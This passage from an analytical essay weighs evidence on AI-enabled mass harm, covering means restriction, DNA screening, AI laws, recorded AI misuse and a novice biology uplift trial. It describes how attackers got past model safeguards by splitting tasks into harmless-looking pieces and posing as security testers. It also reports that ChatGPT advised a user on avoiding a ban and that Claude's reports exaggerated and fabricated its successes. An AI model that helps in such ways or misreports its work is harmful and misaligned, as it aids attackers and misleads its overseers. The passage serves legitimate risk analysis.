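This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. Luck is a good explanation of why false alarms and stray missiles have not started a war, since each was a random event that could have ended badly, but it is a less natural explanation of why leaders with time to think decided, in one war after another, not to use a weapon they had. Those decisions are more relevant to misuse than the false alarms, because misuse is also deliberate. They are evidence that something restrained people who had both the means and a motive, though they don't show that the restraint will last.

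It's much harder to say how far that restraint would carry over to AI. Deterrence and taboo act on governments, which have territory to lose and a reputation to protect. They could discourage a government from attacking with AI if the victims could identify the attacker, which is often difficult with software. They would do little to restrain the apocalyptic residual. Controlling materials works against every kind of attacker, but a trained model is a file that people can copy, so the equivalent of enriched uranium would have to be something else that the attacker needs.

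### When British gas lost its poison

The best evidence that changing a default can stop individuals comes from suicide. In the 1950s, British households cooked with coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Producers gradually replaced it, first with gas made from oil and then with natural gas, which contains almost no carbon monoxide. By 1971, natural gas made up 69 per cent of the household supply.

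*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) compares this change with British suicide figures from 1960 to 1971. Suicides by domestic gas fell in every age group and in both sexes as carbon monoxide levels fell, and total suicides fell too. *Suicide and Deliberate Self-Harm* (Wells, 1981) reports that the overall rate in England and Wales fell from 121 per million people in 1963 to 80 in 1970. If it had stayed at the 1963 level, about 6,700 more people would have killed themselves over those years. Without the fall in gas suicides, the overall rate would have risen slightly.

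Other changes in the 1960s may also have saved lives. Doctors wrote more than twice as many prescriptions for antidepressants in 1970 as in 1963, and the Samaritans, a charity that listens to people in distress, grew quickly. But the decline levelled off in 1971, when the carbon monoxide content fell below 2 per cent, while the Samaritans went on expanding for years. Suicide rates rose between the early 1960s and the early 1970s in 15 of the 18 European countries that one large study compared.

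The number of people who wanted to die does not seem to have fallen either. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, point out that unemployment was rising, which in Britain had usually meant more suicides. Between 1955 and 1980, suicide by means other than gas rose and fell closely with unemployment (a correlation of 0.88). The pressure on people seems to have continued, but a common method of suicide was no longer available.

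Some people did switch to another method, but far fewer than the number whose deaths were prevented. Kreitman found that suicides by other means generally increased, markedly in some groups. A later review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, found that gas suicides fell in all 13 countries with usable figures, but that suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, including England, Wales and Scotland. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports no compensating rise in Britain, which is inconsistent with these figures.

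The Netherlands is a counterexample. Gas suicides fell by about 97 per cent, but the overall suicide rate rose as much in provinces that had finished converting to natural gas as in those that had not yet converted. Kreitman replied that few Dutch people had ever used gas for suicide, so removing it could not have made much difference. Removing a method helps to the extent that people depend on it.

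In a more deliberate example, Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell by half after the government withdrew the most dangerous pesticides. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports some switching there too, but too little to cancel the gain. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, looked at 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies and concluded that several such restrictions work, although they rated 12 of the reviews critically low in quality.

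This evidence contradicts the idea that someone determined to act will always find a way, but it applies only partly to mass violence. A suicidal crisis often passes, so an obstacle that delays a person for a day may save a life, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for years. The comparison fits organized groups worst and fits best the disturbed, impatient individuals Amodei worries about, who might give up if the easiest route closed.

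The British case also fits poorly with the view that safety comes from choice, because the gas industry changed its fuel for technical and commercial reasons and the lives saved were a by-product. The new gas reached nearly every home, and households could not order the old kind from a rival supplier, whereas someone refused by one AI model can try another.

### Defences outside the model

Kapoor and Narayanan think it is a mistake to look for safety inside the AI model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives only brittle protection, and they believe this weakness is permanent because a model often lacks the information to determine how its output will be used.

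They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarize an employee's public profile and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. A salesperson could ask for the same things. Only the criminal's own software combines the steps into an attack, so the model never receives the full plan. A developer could stop this only by also refusing many honest customers. *AI safety is not a model property* adds that such misuse doesn't require anyone to bypass the model's rules.

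They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block fraudulent sites, and operating systems can limit what an intruder can reach. Engineers developed these protections against human criminals, but most of the protections work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Rescorla (2026), an internet security specialist, agrees that developers can't in practice prevent misuse by sophisticated users.

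The argument is convincing for phishing but less so for biological weapons. Hardly anyone has an innocent need for step-by-step help in making a pandemic virus, so a filter can refuse such requests while rarely blocking honest users. Context still matters for many of the smaller questions about the process. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that training a model to refuse can slow down casual attackers, and the argument from human motives is largely about casual attackers. Refusals that experts can get around may still stop the people whom AI would newly make dangerous.

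### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

AI helps people protect systems as well as attack them. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) notes that banks already use AI to spot fraudulent payments within milliseconds. A model trained on a power grid's normal readings could also raise the alarm before equipment is damaged.

Kapoor and Narayanan think software's defenders often gain more than attackers do from tools that find flaws in programs. These tools work far faster than any person and have been free to download for years, and criminals could use them as easily as anyone. But a program's owner can run them on the full code before release and fix what they find, while an outsider usually sees less of the code. The tools became a normal part of defence, and no ban was needed.

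They admit that the change was painful. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could take down major shopping sites, and worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) caused billions of dollars in damage. They expect AI to upset the balance again for a while, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at the greatest risk because they are badly defended now.

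A further difficulty comes from their own theory that AI will change the economy slowly because organizations take years to adopt new tools. They acknowledge that attackers can adopt the tools without this delay, but a hospital can't. If organizations are as slow as they say, criminals will have the new tools well before most of their victims do, even if the tools eventually favour defence. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, defenders might catch up sooner, though they would also have less time to prepare for each new generation of models.

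A software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but defence against an epidemic is much slower. The most promising time to stop a biological attack is therefore while the attacker is still trying to obtain materials.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order screen requests by comparing the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. An attacker who has instructions from an AI system still has to get the DNA from someone, which makes it the nearest thing to enriched uranium in this field.

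Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose team ran the test that Amodei cites, described it to the United States Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With FBI approval, Esvelt (2024) and his colleagues ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people. The buyer used a false name, had no connection with influenza research and claimed to work for an organization that does no laboratory experiments. Of 38 companies, 36 sent the DNA, and together they sent enough to make the virus three times over. Esvelt adds in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that some of the companies that sent the DNA check their orders.

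Esvelt attributes the barrier's almost complete failure to a lack of government oversight, though the failure can also look like evidence for the pessimists. Everything the companies did was legal, and no American law regulated DNA synthesis. The companies didn't want to sell dangerous sequences to the wrong people, but no authority told them which researchers were legitimate. Their trade group had asked Congress to regulate them.

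Gammack, an executive in the industry, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* why the companies want rules: screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a company that skips it may win the business. AI companies face the same temptation over their filters. Gammack also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything on the list. A law requiring every company to screen would therefore need to come with better screening.

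A new U.S. policy on DNA screening covers only federally funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, which calls on Congress to close the gap for other buyers. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would do so by directing the Secretary of Commerce to make companies screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A California bill would set similar rules for that state.

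Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad support for such a law from both parties and the industry, but says gridlock in Congress is an obstacle. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies selling in the United States would have to screen, and that competition would then push companies towards safety.

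Even the people campaigning for screening don't expect it to be complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 of more than 80 per cent of companies screening, and 90 per cent recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also sets the goal that outsiders should be unable to tell which companies might let an order through. This last goal matters a great deal because, if one company in ten is careless, an attacker choosing blindly will probably pick a careful one, but an attacker who knows which company is careless will go straight to it.

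### Legal duties on AI developers

The main laws on advanced AI models require developers to look for dangers and report them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks it covers include help with weapons and cyberattacks.

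California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

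The California law changes the filter game, though it doesn't require developers to have a misuse filter. A company that promises a filter in its published plan and later removes it must publish the change and its reasons, so rivals and customers will know. This addresses the problem of promises that nobody can check, but it does much less to reduce the temptation to drop the filter. The company may still do so openly, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a popular model earns.

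### Safeguards that work 99 per cent of the time

A pessimist can accept all of this and still object that a safeguard that usually works is not good enough when a single failure would be catastrophic. The one-third fall in British suicides was a great success because each life saved was a gain in itself, but preventing a third of civilization-ending attacks would help very little.

How serious this is depends on the number of attempts. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

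| Number of attempts | Safeguards stop 90% | Safeguards stop 99% | Safeguards stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

The dispute about institutions depends on how many serious attackers AI creates, which nobody has measured. If it creates thousands, as Amodei fears, the objection is very strong, and hardly any realistic safeguard would be enough. If there are ten in a generation, good safeguards make disaster unlikely.

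Safeguards can also reduce the number of attempts. Many people in Britain didn't look for another method of suicide once household gas was no longer poisonous, and some would-be attackers may never begin if the first steps are hard. If a DNA company reports someone's order to the police, that person may not get to try again.

Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a good one. If a model's filter stops 90 per cent of attackers, DNA screening stops 90 per cent of the rest and the police stop 90 per cent of those who remain, only one in a thousand gets through. This is optimistic because it assumes that attackers who beat one safeguard are no more likely to beat the next. A skilled and patient group would probably be better than average at beating all three. Layered safeguards should work best against careless novices, who are also the attackers whose numbers AI increases most.

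### Open-weight models and borrowed time

Even a developer with excellent filters has no control over other companies' open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A filter on a leading model may therefore delay wide access to a dangerous new ability by only a few months.

The delay may be longer for particular skills. The four-month figure measures general ability, and a developer could leave dangerous biology out of the training data of a model it plans to release. But nothing guarantees that every developer will do this, and a single capable release would end the delay.

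Kapoor and Narayanan oppose government bans on such releases because there is no physical bottleneck to control and a ban would need ever more intrusive enforcement, from model licences to limits on where researchers may travel. A ban would also restrict companies and users who had done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later undid most of those restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

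They propose instead using the months before a capability spreads to strengthen everything else, from hospital computers to DNA screening. They accept that this is hard for governments, because many agencies and legislators have to act together, and in the United States any of them can block or delay the work. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.

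Software companies can often fix a known flaw within four months, so a short delay helps them. Legislation takes much longer. More than two years after Esvelt's July 2024 testimony, Congress had still not required screening for buyers without federal funding.

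## What the record of AI misuse shows so far

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by late 2025, though safeguards against misuse are still patchy. The behavior of some of these users offers a partial test of the competing arguments.

If incentives drive misuse, it should be common where it is easy and the user gains a lot, and rare where the user gains nothing. If a few people will always want mass destruction, some of them should try to use AI for it as soon as AI is useful enough, however little they gain. If institutions and defaults decide the outcome, misuse should be most common where safeguards are weakest, and stronger safeguards should reduce it. The first and third predictions are compatible because safeguards make misuse harder and therefore less attractive.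 Evidence that AI crime is concentrated where it is profitable fits both sides' arguments.

### Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images

Fraud matches the first prediction well. Scammers use AI to clone the voice of a relative or a company director and ask for money, and some executives have transferred millions to them. Criminals also use AI to fake compromising pictures for blackmail. A database of AI incidents kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development shows many more monthly reports of harmful AI-generated content now than in 2021.

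However, Bengio and colleagues warn that systematic data remain limited on how common or severe these crimes are. Incident databases depend on someone reporting the crime, and fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment. A rise in reports may also partly reflect more attention to AI. The evidence shows that AI-assisted fraud is widespread, but not how much fraud AI has added.

The evidence on fake intimate images is somewhat better because researchers have asked people directly. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said someone had made such images of them without their consent, though some victims never find out.

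Many people who make these images earn nothing from them. They may want to humiliate a former partner or a classmate. If that satisfaction counts as a gain, so does the result of almost any act, and the prediction about incentives can never be proved wrong. The images suggest a slightly different rule, that misuse is common when many people already want the result and a cheap product supplies it with little risk of punishment.

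Defaults also matter here. Many image generators have safeguards, but users sometimes get around them or switch to products without any, including purpose-built "nudify" apps. Developers can also leave sexual material out of a model's training data, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an increasingly effective barrier.

### Hacking for money

Criminals and state-backed groups both use AI to attack computer networks. So far, AI has mostly made familiar methods faster or let attackers use them on more targets. Attacks are increasing, but Bengio and colleagues caution that better detection could explain part of the rise.

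AI has helped some criminals with few skills of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes one who knew only basic coding but sold AI-written ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Anthropic's 2026 report of the same title covers suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. In another attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

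The same hackers claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If that was true, they could have caused physical damage, but extortionists would gain more by threatening damage than by causing it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had sought help with writing malware. Only 6.5 per cent had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

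Those ratings measure how worrying an account's activity was, not the chance that an attack would succeed. The researchers also chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they say improved detection may explain some of the increase. The figures are good evidence that hackers are giving AI more dangerous work, but we can't use them to estimate how many hackers use AI or how much damage it adds.

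### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking was an attempt to steal secrets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic reports that the group stole data but does not describe any destruction.

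The group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked harmless on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as starting a break-in or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. But Claude's reports exaggerated its successes and sometimes included false ones. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its reported discoveries were public information, so the hackers had to check its results.

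Anthropic's systems detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it found, warned the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. This ended the group's known use of Claude, but several intrusions had already succeeded.

Some outside security researchers questioned how autonomous the attack had been. They also complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers, that others could use to check its account. The 80 to 90 per cent figure comes only from the company's analysis of its own records, and it is hard to interpret because one decision by a person can matter more than hours of automated scanning.

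Anthropic's September 2026 report covers later attacks, and Anthropic published some technical evidence with it. Anthropic says every kind of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, now works in much the same way as GTG-1002 did. If so, ordinary criminals took less than a year to adopt a method that a well-funded state group used in 2025.

### Weapons makers

The clearest examples of destructive misuse in the September 2026 report involve conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, tried to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and strike without human approval.

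Claude's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. By the time Anthropic found and banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that it could run without Claude.

These people already had weapons expertise and equipment, so they used AI mainly in place of software engineers. Their reasons for the work were ordinary, such as fighting a war or winning a military contract. The cases fit the argument from competition better than the fear that AI will arm novices who want destruction for its own sake.

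### Violent attackers who consulted chatbots

Several people who have carried out or planned violent attacks since January 2025 had used chatbots, but it is much harder to tell what difference this made. Las Vegas police said a soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. A federal court filing said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also researched explosives with an AI chat program. No one other than the attacker died in either case.

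The most detailed evidence comes from the case of a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports that the State Attorney's Office released more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he asked eight questions about guns and 11 about mass shootings on the morning of the attack. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT told him.

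He already had the guns and could easily have found most of this information elsewhere, so the attack would probably have happened without the practical advice. It's harder to judge the effect of a year of conversations about loneliness, suicide and extremist violence. ChatGPT suggested crisis hotlines, but it also kept answering. OpenAI denies responsibility for the attack, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into the company.

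In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before committing suicide. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier for describing gun violence. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the risk was not "credible and imminent".

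ChatGPT may have contributed more to this attack than to the one in Florida. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), it advised the attacker on how to avoid a second ban. A further Mother Jones investigation, relayed by Armed with Reason (2026) in *GVPanorama*, found that the chatbot had helped with building guns. If that is right, ChatGPT gave real technical help, though nobody knows whether the attacker would otherwise have found another weapon. The police already knew of other worrying behaviour, and a call from OpenAI might have prompted them to act. A company rule about when to report a user may therefore have mattered as much as any of the model's answers.

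Another case suggests that AI can influence people's motives as well as their abilities. A man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions, including a belief that she had tried to poison him. If a court accepts this, it will complicate Amodei's view that AI gives people new abilities without changing what they want.

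By April 2026 only a few attackers were known to have used chatbots, although threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones they were seeing more cases. Police sometimes intervene in time. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) reports that police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI.

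A growing list of such cases would not by itself show that chatbots cause violence. As more people use AI for everyday questions, investigators will find chatbot conversations on more killers' phones even if the chatbots did not influence the killings. Better evidence would be a rise in the total number of attacks, or attacks by people who could not have carried them out before they had AI.

### No confirmed AI-assisted mass destruction

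As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a biological, chemical or nuclear attack in which AI gave the attacker significant help, or any other AI-assisted attack that killed people on anything like the scale Amodei and Bostrom fear. The deadliest attack described above was a shooting that killed eight people.

Some people may have taken early steps towards something worse. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such research can also have legitimate uses, so a blocked request is weaker evidence of intent to kill than a shooting is.

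Refusals by AI models can't fully explain why there have been so few attacks. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If people can still get such help, something else must be holding most potential attackers back, such as a lack of interest, patience, materials or practical skill.

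This pattern supports the objection that violent people prefer familiar methods even when AI could help them with others. We would also expect it if AI could not yet help novices enough with difficult methods.

### How much AI helps a novice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that possibility directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

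The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured how much help they could give rather than how often they would refuse. The main result was the share of people in each group who completed three core tasks. The table compares these shares with the researchers' assumptions when planning the trial and with a forecast by subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

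| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The researchers and forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Instead, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

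Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical analysis. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. They put the chance that AI helps at all at about 85 per cent.

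AI users tended to get further, even when they didn't finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

AI does much better on written tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The novices in the trial could use o3 too. One explanation for the gap is that beginners, unlike specialists, may not know what to ask or how to spot a bad answer, and that no chatbot can teach manual skill through text alone.

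### Why the estimates differ

Amodei reports a possible doubling or tripling from Anthropic's own mid-2025 measurements. This partly overlaps with the trial's result, whose range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes a doubling but not a tripling.

The estimated danger depends heavily on which figure is used. In the invented example with 80 people able to attack, multiplying the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1.4 would raise the risk of catastrophe from 7.7 to about 11 per cent, while tripling that chance would raise the risk to 21 per cent.

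Part of the gap may come from what researchers measured. Most earlier studies with human participants asked them to find information or write a plan, the tasks where a chatbot should help most. Participants in the trial had to do the physical work themselves. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but a real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials. If getting these is the main obstacle, even the trial could overstate how much AI raises the chance of an attack.

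However, the trial may understate what newer models can do. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. But the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment concerns a much newer model and more capable users, so it doesn't contradict a small effect on novices in 2025.

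The difference matters for the argument from rare people because AI that mainly helps well-resourced groups would make an organization like Aum Shinrikyo more dangerous without creating the thousands of newly capable individuals that Amodei fears. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. No public trial has repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

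### What the record leaves out

AI developers supply much of the evidence about misuse, but each can see only what happens on its own systems. Anthropic's reports, for example, are mostly about Claude. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model that a criminal runs on a private computer. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and they may want to look vigilant or avoid embarrassment. Anthropic says it picked its September 2026 cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical.

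Other cases stay hidden because governments often classify information about their own or their enemies' weapons programmes. Laws on biological and chemical weapons also limit the experiments that researchers can do or publish.

The record also lags behind the technology. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its less capable models. The only case involving its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have worked, but attackers may also have had little time or opportunity to use these models, or may have escaped notice.

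A few years without a disaster are weak evidence about how likely rare disasters are, and any AI able to guide a novice through a biological attack would be very recent.

Failed plots could be more informative, because there should be many of them for every success. If thousands of people were already trying to use AI for mass killing, police and developers would probably be uncovering serious attempts in far greater numbers than the public record contains. The small number of known attempts is some evidence that there are not many attackers today, but it is little evidence against a single patient group that has avoided commercial chatbots.

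## How earlier predictions of mass destruction turned out

Predictions about nuclear and biological weapons are easier to judge than predictions about AI, because most of their deadlines have passed. Both kinds of prediction are based on hostile motives and the spread of the ability to act on them.

### Snow and Kennedy on the spread of the bomb

Snow was right about China, the only country he named, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, within the six years he had allowed in 1960. The several other states he expected did not follow in time, unless we count France, which had already tested a bomb. He had also written that within ten years "some of those bombs are going off", but no nuclear weapon exploded in the 1960s except in tests. He predicted all this only if there was no test ban. What followed the partial ban of 1963 looks more like the future he feared than the one he wanted,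 because the superpowers went on testing underground, as the ban allowed, and kept building weapons.

Snow included accidents in his prediction and wrote that "the motives don't matter". He was right that accidents would happen. In 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Snow had allowed for the number of weapons and the many ways to mishandle them, but not for engineers' ability to design a bomb that could crash without a nuclear explosion.

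President Kennedy also tied his warning to a test ban. Asked in March 1963 whether he still hoped for one, he said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

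By the end of 1975, six countries had nuclear weapons, or seven counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. In *For Security's Sake*, Bunn (2018) counts nine in 2018, the same number as 30 years earlier. Kennedy said "may" and gave no probability, so the low count doesn't prove him wrong, but it is far below the number he feared.

### What the experts told Senator Lugar

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the United States Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their average answers. A dirty bomb (fourth row) is an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material.

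| Event, anywhere in the world | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Outcome after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 29.2% | None |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 19.7% | 32.6% | None |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20.1% | 30.5% | None |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 27.1% | 39.8% | None |
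| Number of new nuclear states | 1.8 | 4.0 | One at most |

The possible new nuclear state is North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006 but may already have had one when the experts replied. The experts did worst at predicting the number of new nuclear states. Only eight of the 77 who answered expected fewer than two within ten years, and only three of 63 expected fewer than two within twenty.

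The absence of attacks is weaker evidence against these predictions. The Lugar survey put the combined risk of an attack with weapons of mass destruction as high as 70 per cent over ten years, which still left at least a 30 per cent chance of none. Only the four respondents who had called a nuclear attack 100 per cent certain were proved wrong when none occurred.

In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) calculated how much the absence of attacks should have changed the experts' estimates. They treated the spread of answers as a starting belief and updated it to reflect the absence of attacks, which lowered the ten-year nuclear estimate from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent. They offer this only as an illustration, because they doubt the quality of the survey. One reason for doubt is that about 13 of the 79 answers on nuclear attack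 within ten years fell between 50 and 59 per cent, compared with one in each neighbouring range. Some of these respondents may have written "50 per cent" to mean that they didn't know. Together, the answers in this range account for more than eight points of the 29-point average.

Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, but many people who cited it left that out. In an appendix to the same study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list a news post whose headline presented his 70 per cent figure for any kind of attack as the chance of nuclear terrorism. They also quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and may bring them funding. Experts who raise false alarms could lose credibility, but a ten-year forecast delays that loss.

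One of the participating experts looked back at the answers in December 2009, near the end of the first five years, and called them pessimistic in the Arms Control Wonk post *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

### Allison and the commission of 2008

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known forecast of nuclear terrorism. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, Allison (2004) wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead" unless Washington changed course quickly. In a later article on the Belfer Center's website, he gave the deadline as 2014 and stated the condition more exactly, saying the forecast applied if governments stayed "on autopilot, doing no more and no less than they are doing today".

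Allison also sat on the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress set up in 2007. Its 2008 report, *World at Risk*, similarly warned that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

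Some specialists disagreed at the time. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reports that several speakers at a counterterrorism conference doubted the risk was so high. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, also criticized the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association.

Whether the commission was wrong depends partly on what it meant by a weapon of mass destruction. In the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, Allison describes the question as how likely a successful nuclear or biological terrorist attack was, and neither happened. His description excludes the broader definition in American criminal law, which also covers home-made bombs. Prosecutors used that definition in April 2013 to charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber for his pressure-cooker bombs.

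In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) attributes the absence of a nuclear terrorist attack to prevention, including the damage done to al-Qaeda, the nuclear agreement with Iran and a series of summits on securing nuclear material. If he is right, governments changed course and his forecast, which assumed they wouldn't, no longer applied. But in January 2009, halfway through the decade his forecast covered, he told Congress that the margin of safety was shrinking. North Korea had gone from two bombs to ten, Pakistan's arsenal had tripled and al-Qaeda had rebuilt its leadership. The summits began in 2010, so they can't explain why there was no attack in the first half of the decade.

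After giving prevention this credit, he made a second forecast. He put the chance of a successful nuclear terrorist attack in the decade that began in 2015 at better than even, because he thought new dangers had matched the successes of prevention. That decade also passed without an attack. If the chance had been exactly 50 per cent in each decade, the chance of two decades without an attack would have been 25 per cent.

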